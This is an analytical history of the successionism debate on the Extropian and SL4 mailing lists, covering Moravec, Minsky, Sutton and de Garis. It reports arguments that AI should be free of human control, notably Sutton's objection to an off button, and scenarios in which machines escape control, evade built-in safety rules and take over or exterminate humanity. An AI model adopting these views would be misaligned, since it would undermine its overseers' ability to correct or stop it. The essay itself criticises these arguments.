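# Should superhuman AI succeed humanity? The debate on the Extropian and SL4 mailing lists

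## The mailing lists and the question they asked

Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, subscribers to two e-mail lists, Extropians and SL4, argued about what should happen to humanity once machines became more intelligent than people. Both lists were part of transhumanism, a movement that aims to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other biological limits, including those on human intelligence. Some subscribers asked whether it would matter if superhuman machines replaced humanity. Answers included that it might be acceptable, that it might be good, and even that people might have a duty to help it happen. Writers now call these views "successionism", but at the time they had no name or membership.

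### How one list grew out of the other

The Extropians mailing list grew out of a magazine called *Extropy*. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California and changed his name from Max O'Connor, published the first issue in 1988 with his friend T.O. Morrow. They printed 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a half-admiring, half-alarmed portrait of the movement by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The word "extropy" was coined as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The e-mail list followed in 1991, and More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

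The institute also ran conferences, but the list probably mattered more, in the judgement of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) recalls that many people first met transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. The more thoughtful regulars he remembers included Anders Sandberg, later a neuroscience student in Sweden, the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko. He concedes that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly".

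Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist, was another regular. In November 2000, More introduced vetting for new subscribers to keep out troublemakers. Yudkowsky (2000) protested in *Re: Extropians Mailing List* that barriers would kill the list, which he thought was mainly useful as a "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists".

By then, small groups had been splitting off from the Extropians list for some time to discuss narrower topics. *Singularity mailing list*, a message of September 1998, advertised one new list on the nature of superintelligence and another on practical ways to survive its arrival. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted to the Extropians list in April, announced a list for people who wanted to create superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. This was the most activist of the early lists, and its charter excluded the ethics of succession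 by ruling out any discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Yudkowsky called that a legitimate question and referred it back to the Extropians list, "the original parent of this list".

SL4 came next. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. Five months later, Yudkowsky, the Extropians poster Brian Atkins and others set up the Singularity Institute to build superhuman AI. Human extinction had come up on SL4 by 12 March, when a subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* story in which Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A (2000), a software executive, replied three weeks later. He proposed to extend humanity's control of the universe through automation while holding back any growth that would "dilute our essential humanity".

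SL4 stands for "shock level 4". Yudkowsky had devised a scale of how much future a person can contemplate calmly, from level 0, today's technology, through life extension, nanotechnology and human-level AI to level 4, where superhuman minds end life as people know it. The scale measures composure, not knowledge or enthusiasm. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) put New Age believers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance" and added that it endorsed no level as correct. That caveat matters because a level 4 poster could discuss the end of the human species calmly, and readers of the archive can easily mistake the tone for approval.

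One early subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as a split from Extropians for people who wanted to talk coherently about "the most shocking stuff". Yudkowsky moderated it accordingly, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) he called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with little patience for rehashing the basics. The split caused no feud. The Extropy Institute lent SL4 its server for that first live chat, and SL4's chat page later noted that many people spent time in both places.

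### Singularity, superintelligence, uploading

The statistician I. J. Good set out the central idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named it the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several routes to it besides AI: computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain.

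List members used the word "Singularity" in different senses. Molloy (2000), answering Atkins on Extropians, posted a text that described it as the "blowup" phase of exponential growth in information, 10 to 140 years away. Finney and Hanson (1998) discussed how fast progress would be, and Finney pictured "social shear", with some people racing ahead while others hung back. The group around the Singularity Institute used the word more narrowly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, described the Singularity as whatever follows from the rise of greater-than-human intelligence in any form. Nearly all the arguments about succession depend on this narrower sense.

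A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. List members also called it an "SI" or a "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction. Speed alone would not make a mind superintelligent. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong kind that thinks in a qualitatively better way. He asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would produce a single human insight.

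Uploading means moving a person's mind into a computer. In Bostrom's outline, someone scans the brain in enough detail to work out its network of neurons, perhaps by slicing it thinly and viewing the slices under microscopes. They then combine that network with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer. If this works, the resulting mind has the original person's memories and personality. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person survives the process.

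### Humanity as an early phase

More wrote the movement's creed, the Extropian Principles. According to Bostrom, they emphasized boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the libertarian idea that free choices produce order without a planner. More later replaced spontaneous order with "open society". The underlying idea, which Bostrom traces to Darwin, was that present humanity looks more like an early stage of evolution than its end. Goertzel quotes the Extropians' own statement of purpose, which refers to continuing "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form and limits".

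That phrase leaves open who goes beyond the limits. It could equally describe a person who becomes something more or a robot that carries on after the person has gone. Julian Huxley, the biologist who seems to have coined "transhumanism", was clearer in 1957 when he wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In More's self-transformation, too, the self is what changes. But Goertzel also saw the other reading. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose books presented intelligent machines as humanity's children, telling an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel found this hard to reconcile with More's picture of a benevolent superior human, and he thought the contradiction was both the movement's core weakness and a main source of its energy.

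The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because More was describing what a person might become, while Moravec was forecasting what would happen to the people who stayed as they were. Moravec did not seem troubled by his forecast.

### What exactly was the question?

From here on, succession means that superhuman AI replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not any humans survive. Three claims about it are easy to confuse. The first is that succession is acceptable, meaning that nobody does wrong by causing or allowing it. The second is that it is good, meaning that a world where it happens is better than one where it does not. The third is that it is obligatory, meaning that people act wrongly if they could bring it about but refuse.

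Succession could be good but impermissible if the better world could be reached only by a crime. A person could believe that a civilisation of machines would be better than ours and still deny that anyone may kill to create it. Succession could also be obligatory without being good, because if every available future is bad, people may have a duty to choose the least bad one. An argument that machines would live better lives than humans therefore bears directly only on whether succession is good. Showing that it is permissible or obligatory requires further premises about rights and duties.

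How humanity is succeeded matters as much as whether it should be. Succession could be a replacement, in which existing people die or die out and something else carries on, or a transformation, in which existing people change step by step into something more than human. The boundary between the two depends on what it takes for a person to survive. If an upload is only a copy, and the scan destroys the brain, then a world that uploads everybody has killed everybody and left only copies. Vinge saw that even slow growth raises this difficulty. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, looking back, with "the soul that it was originally".

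Vinge is the clearest example of someone who predicted succession without endorsing it. He thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because no government could risk letting a rival get there first. He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes and admitted that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. Yudkowsky, by contrast, changed "Singularitarian" from a word for people who forecast the Singularity to one for people who work to bring it about. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and acts accordingly.

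Even this was not an endorsement of replacement. The document required a Singularitarian to be willing to share whatever fate befalls most of humanity. Someone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else "out in the cold" was merely a "posthumanist". Someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things could belong, provided they expected to die as well. People with opposite views on succession could therefore both be Singularitarians.

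### Four cases

In the first case, everyone gradually uploads by choice and grows into a superhuman mind. For anyone who thinks that people survive the process, this is transformation, because biological humanity ends but no one is lost. It is also what the transhumanist ethos recommends most plainly. Yudkowsky's *Principles* hold out "endless growth for every human being", and Vinge hoped that in the best possible Singularity humans would "become their own successors". The case is simple partly because it assumes that everyone agrees. Vinge allowed for people who would rather stay as they are, and asked that they be treated benignly.

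Now suppose that humans survive but no longer matter. Machines make every important decision and people live in comfort. Nobody dies or is transformed, so this is succession alone, what Vinge called "the passing of humankind from center stage". "No longer matter" could mean that people have lost all influence over events but their welfare still counts, or that the machines keep them as an afterthought. An Extropian would have had trouble with either version, because intelligence expands without limit, as the Extropian creed recommends, but people lose any meaningful self-direction, which is also part of the creed.

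In the third case, humans die out childless while machines flourish. Everyone lives a full life, no one is coerced, and the last generation leaves the planet to its machines. The case is a useful test because no one is killed, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to something other than murder, perhaps the loss of the species or of what only humans care about. Transhumanists could make a more specific objection, since they regarded death from old age as a catastrophe in its own right. The *Principles* cite 150,000 human deaths a day as a reason for haste, and Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted his four living grandparents to last until the Singularity. By that standard, the third case is a failure because everyone still dies of old age, which the movement set out to cure.

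In the last case, the machines kill everyone. A person can accept that humanity is an early phase of evolution without having any reason to welcome this. That something may come after present humans does not imply that present humans may be removed to make room for it. Valuing self-transformation is a reason to oppose the killing, since the dead cannot transform themselves, and so is valuing individual choice. To get from the first case to the last, someone has to add a premise, such as that what counts is how much intelligence exists and not whose it is, that a greater mind's interests outweigh those of lesser minds, or that a wiser mind's judgment is decisive. A few people were at least willing to try adding such premises. In the same *Principles*, Yudkowsky considered a "Shiva-Singularity" that exterminates humanity and suggested that all of humanity might still share it as a goal. He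 ranked it far below endless growth for everyone, and he later changed his mind about much of the reasoning behind it.

### Who believed it?

A 2026 post, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counts 256,000 messages over 20 years. The archives show what people who liked writing to mailing lists were willing to post, often in reply to a provocation and sometimes to try out an idea. Subscribers who never posted left no trace, and rules about topics and admission shaped what the rest wrote. A striking message is therefore good evidence that someone made an argument, but poor evidence of how many people agreed with it.

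The closest thing to a contemporary estimate concerns a related view and comes from Yudkowsky, who was defending his own institute. In January 2002 he was answering the sociologist James Hughes, who had written that the Singularity would raise up a "techno-savvy elite while most likely wiping out everybody else". Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity Institute's literature, the discussions on SL4 and the humanistic reasons most people gave for their involvement all contradicted this. Hughes had also described a go-it-alone attitude, on which the best insurance for surviving the Singularity is to work individually at becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky answered that such sentiments were very rare and had found very little agreement, and that he could think of two cases. His count covers only people who professed that attitude, so it would not have included a subscriber who expected machines to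 replace everyone and thought that this would be all right.

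## Machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec came close to that view. He expected robots to push humanity aside, but this did not much alarm him because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University and made his case in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), and several articles published between them. Extropians knew his work well. Max More included Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1994) in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, and in November 1998 a subscriber, GBurch1, reviewed *Robot* for the list.

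### From genes to robots

Moravec's argument starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture changes much faster. In *After Life* (1989), adapted from *Mind Children*, he described a "DNA tape" of about a billion bits, which natural selection had produced over some three billion years. Animals that learn can gain information without growing a new body for every experiment, and people can pass on what they learn by talking. He thought technical society now rediscovers in years what biological evolution took millions of years to find. Once machines can think and act as people do, they can carry this culture forward themselves, and Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that our DNA will then no longer be needed.

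Moravec estimated the date from the retina, the major part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. About a million fibres leave the eye, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions per result. That makes a billion instructions per second for the retina. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions per second for a human brain. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, which would put that much power in a personal computer after about forty years. The factor of 10,000 is a guess, but at that rate of progress a tenfold error either way moves the date by only about seven years.

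Software was the harder part, and Moravec thought that robotics would progress fastest by retracing the evolution of animals. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) sets out four generations of "universal robots", each lasting about a decade. Robots of the 2000s would have the brainpower of a reptile, follow fixed programs and have "the personality of a washing machine". Those of the 2010s would learn from signals of success and trouble, much like circus animals. In the 2020s robots would rehearse their actions in a simulated world before trying them in the real world, and in the 2030s they would reason as well as people and begin to design their own successors. By 1998 Moravec had already had to revise some of this. In his preface to *Robot* he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for had not arrived, and guessed that his schedule was "too bold in the short run and too timid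 in the long run".

### A comfortable retirement

Moravec expected robots to take over people's jobs long before anything else. He proposed taxing the automated companies and paying everybody a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He wanted to keep the word "pension" because he saw the human race as retiring.

For this to work, the companies had to keep paying. Moravec proposed to build the law into the machines that ran them, so that the machines would not want to cheat, and to let only humans vote. He had few qualms about holding "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", since a designer can make a robot that enjoys the role. This is a strange way to treat one's children, and in Moravec's plan people behave like parents only towards the machines they can no longer control.

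Moravec did not expect the control to last. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that robots "could displace us from existence" rather quickly. "Tame" superintelligences might support people for a while, as some grown children look after elderly parents, but he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He argued that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

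Moravec did not see this apparent extinction as a loss, because the machines would be "ourselves in more potent form". He also thought people could join the machines. *After Life* describes an operation in which a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation, and if nothing feels different, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently and removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in a new body.

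A mind in a computer can run faster, make copies of itself and swap memories with other minds. Moravec thought that people who did this would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995), he compared an uploaded human among AIs to a deep-sea diver plodding through a troupe of dolphins. To earn a living there, the human would have to buy better mental procedures from the AIs, one after another, and by the end "it will have become an AI".

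Uploaded people and purpose-built machines therefore end up as the same sort of thing, and Moravec saw little point in asking which of them had inherited the world. He wrote in 1994 that, depending on your point of view, humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. But the difference is a matter of viewpoint only in retrospect, because anyone who refuses the operation, or dies before surgeons can perform it, is not transformed.

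Moravec felt the difference himself. *After Life* introduces the operation by saying that some people hope to live for eons, and that the thought of "being grandly upstaged in this by our artificial progeny is disappointing". He wanted to take full part in the future himself, and would not have needed the operation if he had been content, as a parent, to be outlived.

### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase in his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), which is mostly about living longer and thinking better. Citing memory experiments, he estimated that people store at most about two bits per second, so what a person learned in twelve hours a day for a century would fit on a compact disc. He thought better brains would need better parts, and he expected engineers eventually to replace every part of the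 body and brain. He described this as "making ourselves into machines".

Minsky did not think it made much sense to talk of "us" and "them" when asking whether machines would replace us, and said he preferred Moravec's attitude. He answered the question in his title in the essay's last paragraph: "Yes, but they will be our children."

But most of the essay describes people who change themselves, and a person with a new brain is not that person's own child. If Minsky's replacement brains work, the robots that inherit the Earth will include readers of *Scientific American*, and no one has to be replaced. His conclusion is easy to accept on those terms but harder to accept for machines built from scratch, and about those Minsky was more careful than the slogan suggests. He asked what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make and "who should decide their attributes", and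 he thought people had a duty to see that the work of evolution did not "end up in meaningless waste". Someone could agree with all of that and still refuse to hand the Earth to machines with the wrong attributes.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, considers even the gentler version a pro-extinction view. Torres complains that the label shields people from criticism if they reject AI successors but still want posthumans to supplant the biological species, provided that the posthumans are "transformed versions" of human beings. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what happens to people who decline to be transformed, a question Moravec had thought about at length.

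### The Exes

In January 2001 Hal Finney told the Extropians that Moravec's robots are children of our minds instead of our bodies. He argued that if people honour the body's children and see the mind's as a threat, they must "love our bodies and hate our minds".

Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, replied that Moravec himself "paints some pretty scary pictures" in *Robot*. As Fehlinger remembered the book, unenhanced humans make anyone who wants to grow beyond a certain limit resign from the human race, take a severance payment and leave for space. The first of these ex-humans, or "Exes", then dominate, pick off newcomers as they leave Earth and perhaps hold the planet hostage. He compared this to the free-for-all in a drop of pond water. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, answered the next day that she did not remember any Exes lying in wait. She thought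 such ambushes very unlikely, because space is vast, newcomers would be valuable and "squabbling at the doorway" would waste energy.

Moravec had described the scenario in his essays of 1994 and 1995. The later essay refers back to a "Chapter two", so it evidently comes from the manuscript of the book. Fehlinger was right about the resignation, the severance payment and the pond water. Under Moravec's rule, people on Earth could improve themselves "within broad human bounds", but those who wanted more had to give up their vote, their income and their right to live on the planet. Runaway company divisions in space, cut off when their parent firms failed, would also become Exes.

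Each of them was partly right about the newcomers. Moravec did not describe the Exes, his superintelligent beings, as lying in wait for them. He expected Exes to settle most conflicts by compromise or merger, and he told *Wired* in 1995 (in a remark included in Elon University's collection of predictions) that robots would seldom go to war because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". He imagined latecomers negotiating terms with established Exes, like graduates meeting recruiters, "or Faust soliciting bids for his soul". But he also wrote that any entity that fell behind its neighbours was likely to be eaten, and that this might be routine for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". A few might escape into deep space, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under swooping birds. The Exes would eat latecomers because the latecomers were weak and made of useful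 material, and would not need to hate them or try to keep them out.

In Moravec's account, the Exes absorb Earth rather than hold it hostage. They turn matter into computing machinery, and the region they have converted spreads at nearly the speed of light. The robots defending Earth are "helpless against a wave that subverts their very substance". Earth's inhabitants might continue as simulations inside the new machinery without noticing the change. By Moravec's arithmetic this would take very little capacity, since 10^28 bits would hold the whole human population, while the physical limit for the matter in one human body is about 10^45 bits. Room for everyone does not guarantee everyone a decent life, though. Moravec expected the Minds to replay human history many times, sometimes faithfully and sometimes as fiction, and to think of people about as often as people think of bacteria.

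Some list members rather liked this idea. In March 2001 a subscriber called Mitch joked that the machines could supplant humans in a snap and then put them into a Middle-earth simulation with easy controls on the Balrogs. Molloy replied that such scenarios satisfied both the Extropian urge for transformation and the un-Extropian "pining for preservation". They satisfy both only if the re-created person is the one who was supplanted, rather than a copy of someone who is dead.

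Fehlinger's reply also weakens Finney's argument, whatever one thinks of the details. Someone can fear the Exes simply because they don't want to be eaten, without hating the human mind or caring that its children are made of metal. Finney had a good point against anyone who objects to machines merely because nobody gave birth to them, but people can be proud of what minds produce and still fear some of it, such as nerve gas.

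### The argument, premise by premise

Moravec never laid out the comparison as a formal argument. If he had, it might have gone like this:

1. People should accept being outlived by their children.
2. What matters in a child is what it inherits from its parents.
3. Intelligent machines inherit the work of human minds.
4. So people should accept being outlived by intelligent machines.

The first premise is a problem because it concerns individuals, while the conclusion concerns everybody. Paul Fernhout raised this objection early, in an essay from about 1992, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, posted 2008). He had spent nine months as a visitor in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*, and was shaken when a researcher there told him that robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years and that this was a good thing. The essay points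 out that a person lives for at most about 120 years, but a species has no such limit. New species often branch off from old ones that then carry on, sometimes for longer than their offspring. Parents step aside because they age, but humanity does not have to. Fernhout added that loving a child doesn't mean having "any less wish to live".

People also accept being outlived partly because of who will survive them. A dying grandmother may take comfort in her grandchildren, but she would not have that comfort if machines had replaced them. Of the four cases in the previous section, the comparison best fits the one in which the last humans die peacefully and leave the planet to machines. It gives no support to the case in which the machines kill everyone, because normal children do not kill their parents and no parent thinks they may.

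Transhumanists saw death from old age as a catastrophe that does not become acceptable because one's children escape it, so they could not accept the first premise even for ordinary families.

The second premise is more plausible. The reviewer Tom Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, summarised Moravec as reasoning that minds make people distinctively human, so the children of our minds would be our children "in the more important sense". Adoption seems to support this. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and they pass on their language, habits and jokes. But an adopted child is still a human child, with a capacity for affection, fear and sympathy that the parents did not have to put there. Parents also love a newborn baby, who has not yet inherited any culture, so inheritance may be part of what matters in a child but can't be all of it.

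Parents also care what their children become. If a son becomes a murderer, his parents may still love him, but having raised him does not lead them to condone the murders. Similarly, people who make machines have a reason to care how the machines turn out and to design them carefully, but not to approve of whatever the machines do.

Much depends on the third premise and on what exactly the machines inherit. In *Robot*, as quoted by *The Futurist* (1999), Moravec said that intelligent machines would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". But a machine could learn our skills without sharing our values, just as a burglar can learn locksmithing from a locksmith. Moravec's own design separates the two, with powerful reasoning modules that plan what to do and much simpler conditioning modules that determine which outcomes the machine prefers. Somebody has to choose what goes into the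 conditioning modules. Whether human values could get in without anyone designing them in is discussed later. Fernhout, who had written a simulation of self-replicating robots, told an AI conference how easy it was to make them vicious and how much harder it would be to make them cooperative. Afterwards someone from the Army patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work.

Even if the first machines have humane values, those values might not last. Moravec's Exes constantly redesign themselves, and he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" of which designs survive. He thought they would probably stay decent, because a good reputation is very valuable in a society of immortals. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" he asked. This is a fair argument that Exes would treat one another well, since they have things to trade. It is a much weaker argument that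 they would be kind to people, who would have little to offer, and the same essay predicts that latecomers from Earth will be eaten.

### Would a very strange mind count?

Suppose somebody builds an AI that shares no human feelings or interests and pursues an aim that no person would recognise as worthwhile. Is it humanity's descendant?

A machine is obviously humanity's child in the sense that humans made it, but that sense is too broad for Moravec's purpose. Fernhout worried about an "unstable grey ooze" of tiny machines that might overrun everything and then evaporate, and about robots that might exterminate humanity and soon go extinct themselves. Humans would have made those too, but nobody would call them humanity's best hope for a long-term future, which is what Moravec called his mind children.

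He also needed the machines to bear some likeness to humans, and he described them as "built in our image and likeness". Yet he expected the universe to fill with "unhuman superminds". He could have replied that likeness may only have to hold from one generation to the next, as it does in evolution. Humans descend from fish and do not much resemble them, but each generation resembled the one before, and nobody thinks the family line broke.

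This works as an account of ancestry, but it is a poor reason to welcome one's descendants, because a long enough chain of small steps can lead anywhere, including to something that every earlier generation would have hated. It also covers only machines that change gradually from a human starting point, such as an upload that alters itself over centuries. An AI that is alien from its first day would be humanity's child only in the sense that humans made it.

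### Sutton and the off button

The best-known defender of the comparison today is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in March 2025. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to build AI that learns in real time.

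Sutton has held his view for at least a decade. A *Jacobin* cover story on AI, capitalism and existential risk quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence", which is Moravec's exact phrase, and that "we should not resist succession".

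In an interview for an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length, he said that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children. He asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing, and said that people who discuss AI just assume "we want to be able to control them".

Most parents would be horrified by the off button because their child is already a person, and pressing it would be murder. Sutton's question therefore assumes that an AI has the moral standing of a child. Even if it does, parents control their children all the time, and the police can lock them up once they are grown. A child is also weak for years, grows up among billions of equals, and could not wipe out humanity. If one could, its parents would want some safeguard, perhaps one gentler than an off button.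 The time to think about this is before the child exists, when nobody has a duty to conceive a child who seems likely to kill people.

Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, told the *Journal* that he often hears AI researchers say people can't be trusted on this subject because a "mind virus" makes them favour humans over AI. He had earlier described a version he heard at conferences, in which having children makes people too committed to the human species. He called the idea "crazy" and thought few people believed it, though some who did were very influential. He did not attribute it to Sutton. Still, it fits awkwardly with the comparison of machines to children, which appeals to parents' feelings, because those feelings seem to lead actual parents to the opposite conclusion.

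The *Journal*'s writer then asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". He did not mention children, and no parent would reason like that about a murderous son. Sutton had moved to a different argument, closer to the one that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis was making at the time of the lists, that the greatness of the successors matters regardless of whose children they are.

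## Machines as greater beings than humans

Hugo de Garis thought that intelligent machines could be so much greater than people that building them might be worth the end of humanity. De Garis, an Australian trained as a theoretical physicist, spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain out of electronic circuits. He called the machines he expected to follow "artilects", short for "artificial intellects".

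In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that twenty-first-century politics would center on who or what should be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) named the two sides "Cosmists", who would want artilects to evolve freely, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would want to stop them.

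In August 1997 Finney told the Extropian list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*, in a post titled *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. Finney thought de Garis's forecast resembled Moravec's but was more violent in the short term, since Moravec expected the machines in space to leave Earth alone for a while. Two years later a subscriber posted de Garis's prediction of a war that would kill billions, under the subject line *Artilects & stuff*, and conceded that it was "probably old hat to most". De Garis (2001) gave the fullest statement in *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005.

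### A brain the size of an asteroid

De Garis started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He estimated that if the trend continued, a single atom would store one bit of information by about 2020. An object the size of an apple contains about 10^24 atoms, and he estimated that an asteroid contains 10^40.

Heat is the main obstacle. An ordinary logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so the output alone doesn't determine both inputs. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that destroying information this way must release heat. The minimum is only about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature, but an apple-sized computer erasing 10^39 bits a second would give off more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis's answer was reversible computing, in which each gate has as many outputs as inputs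 and loses no information. The machine computes an answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards to its starting point. Without the heat, engineers could build solid blocks of circuitry instead of flat chips, and he saw no limit to their size until gravity became a problem.

He assumed that each atom could switch in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. The rest is multiplication:

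| | Parts | Bits per second for each part | Total bits per second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^16 | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10^24 atoms | 10^15 | 10^39 | 10^23 |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10^40 atoms | 10^15 | 10^55 | 10^39 |

A brain performs roughly 10^25 operations in a life of 80 years, or about 2.5 billion seconds. Every second, the asteroid would perform as many operations as 10^30 brains do in a lifetime. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, de Garis lowered the asteroid's figure by a factor of 1,000, to 10^52 bits per second, but his conclusions stayed the same.

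The date was wrong, since computer memories in 2020 still used thousands of atoms per bit. The bigger problem is that switching bits quickly isn't enough for intelligence. In the 2008 paper, de Garis wrote that the best supercomputers had nearly reached the brain's 10^16 bits per second but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing, but until it did, his figures showed only how much hardware an artilect might have.

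### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis defined a Cosmist as someone who wants to build artilects and accepts the risk that they will exterminate humanity. Cosmists would point out that people live for about eighty years on a tiny planet, while an artilect could live forever and explore the universe. They would see this vision as a religion that a scientist could believe. They would also say that people are too curious by nature not to build artilects. De Garis also gave reasons to expect artilects that are not reasons to want them. He said that whole industries would come to depend on smarter machines, and that neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead.

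The Terrans' main argument came from de Garis's laboratory, where he built circuits by "evolutionary engineering", generating random variants, testing them, keeping the best and mutating those again. The method works even when the engineer doesn't understand how the resulting circuit works. De Garis thought it was the only way to build anything as complex as a brain, with its quadrillion connections, and that nobody could therefore predict how an artilect would feel about people. He dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans, because further mutations could disrupt any such rule and a clever enough artilect could remove it. Factory tests would not help either, since the machine might escape control during the test. The Terrans therefore held that the only way to eliminate the risk was never to build an artilect.

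Some of his correspondents suggested that people could avoid the conflict by becoming artilects themselves, as Moravec and Minsky had hoped. De Garis thought this naive, partly because not everyone would agree to it. He also calculated that someone who added a few cubic centimetres of artilect to their brain would do only about one part in 10^23 of their thinking with the original. He imagined a mother who puts a grain of artilect into her baby's head and in effect kills the baby, so that even a gentle transformation amounts to replacement. But a share of processing is an odd measure of survival. If the enlarged mind still remembered its childhood and loved its mother, the enormous amount of other processing it did would not obviously matter.

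De Garis admitted that his account of the war was speculative. In his scenario, household robots get smarter every year until some disaster, perhaps a robot that poisons its owners, leads governments to ban further progress. The Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, disguised as miners or perhaps a religious order, and build artilects and a weapon to protect themselves. When the Terrans find out, they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose everyone. They have to strike before the artilects become too strong, but the Cosmists are expecting an attack.

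He estimated the casualties by extending a graph. The Napoleonic wars killed about 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million, so he expected a major war in the late twenty-first century to kill billions, which he called "gigadeath". The graph is weak evidence, because three wars are too few to establish a trend and it leaves out the half-century after 1945, when no war killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The estimate isn't absurd, though, since nuclear weapons could kill billions.

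### Which side was de Garis on?

In 1990 de Garis asked whether one could argue that mankind has a "moral duty" to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. This is the strongest Cosmist claim, but he didn't answer the question. By his own account, he took no side for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose.

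By 2001 de Garis had chosen a side, writing, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He admitted that he had picked the names "Cosmist" and "Terran" to flatter his own side. He kept building artificial brains because he thought dangerous ones were decades away and useful robots would come first. But he also wrote the book to warn people, so that they could stop the Cosmists if most of them wanted to. He described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants.

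The most bloodthirsty passages in the book describe future Cosmist leaders, who would sacrifice a billion lives for one artilect. De Garis said that he was "certainly not one of them". He endorsed running a risk of extinction, and he predicted the war without wanting it, but he never decided whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die. He wrote that his cold side would push ahead and his human side found the idea "totally repulsive", and said he would have to live with the dilemma.

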